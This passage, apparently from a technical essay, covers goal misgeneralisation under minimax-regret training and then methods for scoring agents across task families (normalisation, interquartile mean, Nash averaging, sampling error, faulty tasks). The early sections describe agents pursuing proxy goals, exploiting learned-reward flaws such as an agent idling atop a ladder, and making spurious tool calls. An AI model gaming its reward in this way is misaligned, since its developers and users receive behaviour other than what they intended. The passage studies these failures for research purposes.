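The teacher must be able to produce separating levels, and the reward must be correct in them. But the designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or which levels are separating.

When $\alpha$ was exactly 0, the main version of ACCEL failed because its edits could move walls but not the cheese. A version whose edits could move the cheese filled its store with separating levels, even though the original generator made none. But the designer had to allow the cheese's position to vary. If a simulator can only build levels with the coin at the right-hand end, no teacher can separate the coin from the end of the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general lemma for such cases. Training that is ambiguous between two substantially different goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues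 suggest that a designer in this position may need another approach, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

The assumption about rewards may be harder to satisfy. Designers usually check a reward function on common tasks, but the teacher searches for uncommon ones. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese in one maze in 1,000. Under domain randomisation, a mouse that always fetches the cheese loses at most 0.001 on average, so the bug hardly matters. But its regret is large in exactly those mazes, so a teacher that maximises regret would give the agent more practice in them, just as it does with useful levels.

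Errors of this kind do occur when the reward function is learned from data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, where it has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high in positions from which success was likely, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats imperfect rewards and wrong lessons drawn from the training data as separate sources of misaligned behaviour. Minimax regret addresses only the wrong lessons.

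Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that regret, the distance from the best possible result, can't distinguish a merely suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing the outcome of deploying an agent with the outcome of not deploying it. If the world scores 0.995 without an agent and 1 with the best agent, a policy that scores 0.99 has a regret of 0.01. It satisfies the second theorem with $\varepsilon=0.01$ but leaves things worse than having no agent at all. This can't happen in the grid worlds, because a mouse that does nothing earns 0.

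### Language-model agents

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows a similar failure in language models trained to use tools. Researchers trained agents on factual questions and mathematics problems, with tools such as web search and code execution. They added prompt cues that correlated strongly with a particular tool but had nothing to do with whether a question required it. They then tested the agents on prompts that contained a cue but didn't need the tool, which play the same role as mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Unnecessary tool use rose by up to 39%.

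This is evidence that the agents learned a shortcut, but not necessarily that they acquired a goal of using tools. The remedy was to have a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and to reward the agent based on that judgement. This largely stopped the unnecessary calls without hurting performance on the tasks. It works if the designer already suspects which decisions the agent is getting wrong, whereas a teacher based on minimax regret is supposed to find the problem without that information.

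Judging individual steps may be less effective in longer tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for models that grade intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics, where each step is easy to check. That evidence doesn't show that these models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions, each of which may look reasonable alone. Controlled tests would help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of grid worlds for studying flawed rewards into text for language-model agents. A comparable test of minimax regret would need a way to generate realistic tasks that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and a reliable estimate of the best possible result in each task.

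## Measuring performance across a family of tasks

An agent's score over a family of tasks is an estimate of $J_p(\pi)$ from a limited number of episodes. Two teams can test the same agent and publish very different scores, so readers need to know how each team arrived at its figure. At a minimum, testers should state:

1. the test distribution, meaning the list of tasks or the program that generates them, with any weights
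2. whether the test tasks are new draws from the training distribution or come from another one
3. what the agent knows about its task, how many attempts it gets, and which of them count
4. how they put returns from different tasks on a common scale
5. which statistic turns the separate results into one number, and how large its sampling error is

*Learning to Adapt* (Naveen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) involves most of these choices. It studies a quadcopter that has to follow given flight paths. The controller receives a description of its path, and the score is the expected return over a distribution of paths. The paper reports strong performance on new paths from the training distribution without further training, and fast adaptation to paths from another distribution with a little more training. A controller could do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. The method did up to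 30% better than the alternatives, but that figure comes from the most favourable comparison, so a user should expect a smaller gain on average.

### First attempts and the fair ceiling

In the panel with four buttons and equal odds, the first press succeeds 25% of the time whichever button the agent chooses, so agents' success rates can differ only on later presses.

| Agent | Press 1 | Press 2 | Press 3 | Presses 4 to 10 | Total |
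|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries each button in turn and stays with the one that pays | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 8.5 |
| Presses a random button every time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Always presses the same button | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 |

All three agents would score the same on a test that counted only the first press, however many panels it used. Testers can avoid this by reporting success separately for each attempt.

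The fair ceiling is the Bayes-optimal return of 8.5, so the best agent isn't at fault for earning 1.5 points less than the oracle return of 10. The choice of ceiling matters when we compare results across distributions. If button 1 pays on 70% of panels, the Bayes-optimal return is 9.4. An agent that earns 8.5 under equal odds and 9.0 under these odds seems to improve, from 85% to 90% of the oracle return, but it falls from 100% to 96% of the Bayes-optimal return.

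The number of attempts also matters if testers report the best result instead of the average. An agent that succeeds in 25% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined results on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets two to three hours of play to learn each game. They found that some papers had reported the highest score an agent reached during training, while others had reported its average score at the end. Published results put the algorithm CURL ahead of another, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's more generous protocol, DER's results were far above those published for CURL.

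### Putting tasks on a common scale

Averaging raw returns gives tasks with large rewards more weight, as in the earlier example with tripled rewards. Dividing each return by the oracle return corrects for the size of the rewards, but the resulting score changes if a constant is added to every return. In the T-shaped maze, a return of 3 out of a possible 7 is 43%. If every policy got a bonus of 10 points, the same behaviour would earn 13 out of 17, or 76%.

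Using two reference points avoids this problem:

$$\frac{V_M(\pi)-V_M^{\text{low}}}{V_M^{\text{high}}-V_M^{\text{low}}}.$$

Adding a constant to all returns in a task, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change this score. If the low point on the four-button panel is random pressing (2.5 points) and the high point is the fair ceiling (8.5 points), an agent that earns 7 points scores $(7-2.5)/(8.5-2.5)=75\%$.

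The reference points still act as weights, because a task counts for more when they are close together. Agarwal and colleagues report that the agents DreamerV2 and M-IQN scored above 50 on the Atari game James Bond, where random play is 0 and human play is 1. In an average over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.91, nearly as much as the 0.98 added by playing the other 54 at human level. On the Procgen games, many papers instead divided by PPO's score. This also let a few games dominate the mean, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the estimated lowest and highest possible scores.

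If the reference points come from the agents being compared, adding one agent can change how the others rank. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) scaled the scores of 20 agents to lie between 0 and 1 on each of 54 Atari games. Suppose we scale the scores on two games in the same way, and an agent that does nothing scores 0 on both.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Scaled average without Z | Scaled average with Z |
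|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 50 | **0.81** | 0.44 |
| Y | 60 | 80 | 0.80 | **0.58** |
| Z | 400 | 0 | | 0.50 |

Agent X ranks above agent Y until agent Z is added to the comparison. Z's high score on game 1 shrinks the normalized difference between X and Y on that game, so Y's lead on game 2 now puts it ahead of X. Normalizing scores against fixed reference points would prevent this reversal.

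### Estimating the best score in XLand

Nobody knows the best possible return for every task in a large generated family. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes an early attempt to estimate these returns in XLand, a simulated world in which a program combines landscapes, games and other players into tasks. For each game, the researchers trained a set of agents and took the score of the best mixture of them as 100%. This estimate could rise if better agents appeared later.

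They also did not average the scaled scores, because an average can hide complete failures in a small part of the task space. They could not use the worst-case score either, because some tasks were impossible. Instead, they sorted the scores and reported every percentile from 0 to 50. For example, the 10th percentile is the score that the agent exceeds on about 90% of tasks.

| Stage of training | Tasks with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
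|---|---|---|---|
| After two generations of agents | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After five generations | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The share of tasks on which the agent got any reward hardly changed between these two stages, while the 10th percentile score more than tripled. The median can exceed 100% because the reference score is estimated from other trained agents rather than being a true maximum. The final agent got no reward on 5% of tasks, but it got some reward on every task where human players did, so some of that 5% may be impossible.

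Under the researchers' rule, one agent is better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile up to the median and higher at one or more of them. This avoids weighing a better median against a worse 10th percentile, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. Percentiles above the median don't count, so an agent gains nothing by excelling on a minority of tasks.

The percentiles, like an average, depend on the test distribution. To build the set of 11,746 XLand test tasks, the researchers removed games in which every policy was optimal, added landscapes with features that their generator rarely produced, and balanced the set across degrees of competition and cooperation. A set with more of the easy games would have given the same agent a higher 10th percentile.

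### Four ways to summarise the same results

Suppose three agents each play the same 20 tasks, scored so that 1 is human performance. The worst-decile score is the average of an agent's two lowest scores, which is the CVaR at 10%. The interquartile mean leaves out the agent's five lowest and five highest scores and averages the other ten.

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Worst decile |
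|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.65 on every task | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** | **0.65** |
| Patchy | 0 on 8 tasks, 0.9 on 12 | 0.54 | **0.90** | 0.63 | 0 |
| Outlier | 0.5 on 19 tasks, 10 on 1 | **0.98** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each agent ranks first on at least one of these statistics. The outlier agent's mean comes mostly from a single task. The patchy agent's median would still be 0.9 if it failed a ninth task.

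Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms by the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores from all training runs on all tasks. It is less sensitive to a single huge score than the mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. However, it ignores the worst quarter of scores. An agent that scored 0 on five of the 20 tasks and 0.9 on the others would have an interquartile mean of 0.9. This measure may be acceptable for judging a general improvement in a training algorithm, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy the agent.

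They also suggest the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, counting any score above the target as a shortfall of zero. With a target of 1, the gaps of the three agents are 0.35, 0.46 and 0.48, so the steady agent does best. This statistic makes sense when performance above the target has little value.

Agarwal and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 55 Atari games and found that their ranking depended on the statistic used to summarize the scores. Recent algorithms had generally improved on the median and interquartile mean but seemed to do worse on games where performance was below human level.

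A performance profile includes more of the results. For every score $\tau$, it gives the share of results above that score:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of training run $n$ on task $m$, and $\mathbf 1$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If one agent's curve is never below another's, the first agent also has at least as high a mean, median and interquartile mean. Usually the curves cross. For instance, an algorithm called IQN had more results than its rival Rainbow above any level from twice human performance upwards, and fewer above lower levels.

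A profile doesn't show which tasks an agent did badly on. Specialists A and B have identical profiles, because each gets a return of 10 in one task and 0 in the other. A user who mostly faces task A needs the scores for each task in order to give task A more weight. Testers should therefore publish those scores whichever summary they prefer.

Another statistic estimates the probability that one algorithm beats another on a task picked at random. On Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 40% to 50% probability that UCB-DrAC beats PLR, although UCB-DrAC's developers had claimed an improvement. The statistic ignores the size of each win, so an algorithm could win most tasks by tiny margins, lose badly on the rest, and still score well.

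### Duplicated tasks

Counting one kind of task twice, as Meta-World does with drawers, can reverse a ranking of agents. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this by comparing three agents on a benchmark of three tasks, then adding a slight variant of the third task.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Mean of three | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | **86** | 83.75 |
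| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | **87.5** |

The agents' order has reversed, though their abilities haven't changed, because the skill that task 3 measures now has half the weight instead of a third. Removing exact copies wouldn't solve this, since the variant is a different task with slightly different scores, and two tasks can look different while requiring the same skill.

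The problem also arises when the tasks are opponents. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. The Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, gives all three the same rating. If a second copy of C joins the tournament, A's rating falls to 63 points below the average and B's rises to 63 points above it.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose computing the task weights from the agents' scores. In their method, Nash averaging, one imaginary player chooses a mixture of agents to maximise the expected score, and another chooses a mixture of tasks to minimise it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its mixture alone. Each agent's rating is its average score under the equilibrium mixture of tasks. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread weights.

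For the first three tasks in the table, the player choosing agents uses A about 61% of the time and C about 39%. The player choosing tasks gives task 1 about 70% of the weight, task 3 about 30% and task 2 none. Under these task weights, A and C both average 85.06 and B averages 85.00. Adding the variant of task 3 changes nothing, because the mixture of agents scores slightly better on it than on tasks 1 and 3. Adding an exact copy of task 3 instead would split its 30% equally between the two copies, and the ratings would again stay the same.

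The method therefore lets testers include every task they have without first deciding which ones overlap. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that this has become useful for language models too, because developers test them on many different prompts that may require overlapping skills. It presents a more general rating method that is also unaffected by copies, and notes that some earlier extensions of Nash averaging to games with more players lost this property.

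Nash averaging has its own drawbacks. In the example, agent A's score of 93 on task 2 gets no weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns more generally that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. It also objects that users can't give important tasks more weight. A company that needs an agent mainly for task 2 would learn little from these ratings.

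A small change in the results can also change the weights abruptly. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents have weights close to 50%, 0% and 50%, and an arbitrarily small further change moves all the weight to the first agent. They acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user and that its weights are only as good as the data. The method can't distinguish between two tasks unless some agent performs differently on them.

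When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to the Atari results, human players tied for first place with the best agents of the time. They took this as a sign that the collection of games favoured skills that agents already had. The tie arose because the player choosing the games could put enough weight on those where humans did better. It doesn't show equal ability, because the method gives the same rating to every agent with positive weight in the equilibrium.

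### More episodes or more tasks

Suppose an agent's true average score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the results of single episodes in one task vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. If testers draw $K$ tasks independently from the test distribution and run $n$ episodes on each, the standard error of the mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{K}+\frac{0.4^2}{Kn}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured mean and the mean over the whole task distribution. If testers run 1,000 episodes in total, the standard error depends strongly on how they divide those episodes among tasks.

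| Tasks | Episodes per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

With 10 tasks, an approximate 95% interval extends 0.19 on either side of the mean. Even an unlimited number of episodes on those tasks would reduce the standard error only to 0.095, because the testers would still know nothing about the agent's scores on other tasks. If new tasks take no more effort to add than new episodes, running one episode on each task gives the best estimate of the mean. Testers need repeated episodes to find out how reliable the agent is on a particular task.

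The tasks must also be independent. Suppose 1,000 programming problems come from only ten software projects, and problems from the same project tend to be easy or hard together. If differences between projects account for 0.05 of the variance of 0.09 between tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{10}+\frac{0.04+0.16}{1000}}\approx 0.072,$$

more than four times the figure for independent tasks. Similarly, the 11,746 XLand tasks consist of 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each with seven sets of other players, so they contain less information than 11,746 unrelated tasks would.

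Success rates for subgroups of tasks are less precise than the rate for the whole test. Suppose a test of language-model agents has 200 short tasks and 10 long ones. An agent that completes five of the long tasks has a measured success rate of 50% on them, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so its true rate could easily be 30% or 70%. Estimates of how performance changes with task length therefore depend heavily on a few long tasks, even if the test as a whole is large.

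A small sample of tasks is also likely to miss rare failures. If an agent fails completely on 1% of tasks, a test with 10 tasks contains none of those tasks 90% of the time, and a test with 100 tasks contains none 37% of the time.

When two agents play the same tasks, the difference between their scores can be measured much more precisely than either score. Suppose the difference between their true scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1 across tasks, because the same tasks are hard for both. With 10 tasks and 100 episodes each, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.036. If each agent had played its own random set of 10 tasks, the standard error would be 0.135.

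### What an interval covers

A published error range may cover only some of these sources of error. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the training runs within each task and recalculates the statistic. The set of tasks stays fixed, so the interval covers performance on those tasks. This is appropriate for a claim about 26 particular Atari games, but an interval for video games in general should also include the variation between tasks. In the earlier example with 10 tasks, the standard error would be 0.013 if those tasks were the whole family of interest and 0.096 if they were a sample from a larger one.

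Supporting a claim about a training algorithm also requires several training runs. If agents trained by the same algorithm differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.05, testing one of them on a million tasks still leaves a standard error of about 0.05 in the estimate for the algorithm. Repeated runs can require a lot of computing. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

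"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports an experiment on how the number of training runs affects median scores. Five algorithms were trained 100 times each on Atari 100k, and smaller sets of runs were drawn from the results. Researchers typically published medians from three to five runs, and some had assumed that 20 or 30 would be enough, but a reliable median took closer to 50 to 100. Medians from few runs were also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average improvement over an earlier algorithm.

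### Faulty tasks

More data can't correct for broken tasks. Suppose that the automatic check rejects correct solutions in 10% of a programming benchmark's problems. The highest score an agent can earn by solving problems correctly is then 90%. Two agents that score 88% and 89% look almost equal, but they fail 2.2% and 1.1% of the problems whose checks work, so the first agent makes twice as many mistakes as the second.

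Faulty tasks cause a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. About 18% of failures come from faulty checks if the agent solves half of the sound problems, and about 69% if it solves 95% of them. Examining the problems that good agents fail is therefore an efficient way to find faults, but faults are much more common among those problems than in the benchmark as a whole.

If testers know which tasks are faulty, they can remove them or compare scores with the corrected ceiling. Removing them changes the test distribution, so old and new scores are directly comparable only if the testers recalculate the old ones. An agent that scores above the ceiling deserves investigation, because it may have seen the answers that the faulty checks require. Other checks may accept wrong solutions, which raises scores without improving ability.

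Impossible tasks affect Nash averaging in the same way they affect the worst-case return. If every agent scores 0 on one task, and every other task has at least one agent that scores more than 0, the impossible task gets all the weight and the agents tie. Easy tasks don't cause this problem, so the advice to include every task is safer for easy tasks than for impossible ones.

### Writing the task distribution down

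Testers who know the intended use can define a distribution over tasks and estimate performance under it directly. The Legg-Hutter measure does this for all computable environments, but Balduzzi and colleagues note that it can't be computed and may give too much weight to the simplest tasks. Patel and Balestriero (2025) propose a more practical distribution in *Task Priors*, but they developed it for models that process images and didn't test it on reinforcement learning agents.

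Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a user can then train a simple classifier on those numbers to sort images into whatever categories the user needs. A task here is one way of sorting a set of images. Patel and Balestriero describe it by a table $G$, in which $G_{ij}$ is 1 if images $i$ and $j$ belong to the same category and 0 otherwise. They use an existing model to measure how similar the images are, and make tasks more probable if they group similar images together:

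$$\mu(G)\propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}K_{ij}\right),$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two images and $T$, called the temperature, is a number that the tester chooses. Under this distribution, the probability that images $i$ and $j$ belong together is $1/(1+e^{-K_{ij}/T})$.

The temperature determines how strongly the distribution favours natural-looking tasks. For two images with a similarity of 0.5, the probability that they belong together is over 99% at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 1, and 51% at 10. At very high temperatures, all tables are about equally likely, so most tasks group images at random. Learning from some images then doesn't help with the others, as with the uniform distribution in the no-free-lunch theorem.

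The researchers measure how well another model suits a task by adding up its own similarities $M_{ij}$ over all pairs that belong together. They derive simple formulas for the mean and variance of this sum:

$$\mathbb E=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,p_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the pair belongs together. A tester can therefore estimate both average performance and its variation between tasks without choosing any particular tasks or training any classifiers.

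These formulas treat each pair of images as independent, which allows impossible groupings. Image 1 could share a category with image 2, and image 2 with image 3, while images 1 and 3 are in different categories. For tests with real classifiers, Patel and Balestriero instead assign categories to the images one at a time, favouring the category that already contains the most similar images. This gives a valid task but only approximates the intended distribution.

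They used this procedure to create tasks with two categories from a standard image collection and tested 33 models on them. Models with higher average accuracy also tended to vary less from task to task. The formulas showed the same pattern on 8,192 images, and their results correlated with the accuracy of the trained classifiers, though not perfectly.

High averages may go with low variation partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If a model's average accuracy is 70%, its variance across tasks can be as high as 0.21, but with an average of 90% it can't exceed 0.09. So the result doesn't necessarily mean that better models are more consistent beyond the effect of this limit.

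The choice of prior may also have affected the ranking. EfficientNet models did best under the formulas, beating more modern designs, but the researchers had used an EfficientNet model to measure the similarities that defined the tasks. A prior based on several different models might be fairer, and the method allows this because multiplying two of these distributions is equivalent to adding their similarities. Patel and Balestriero say the method has yet to be shown useful for language models. Applying it to agents would also require a way to describe how whole environments vary, including the effects of actions, which a table of image similarities doesn't provide.
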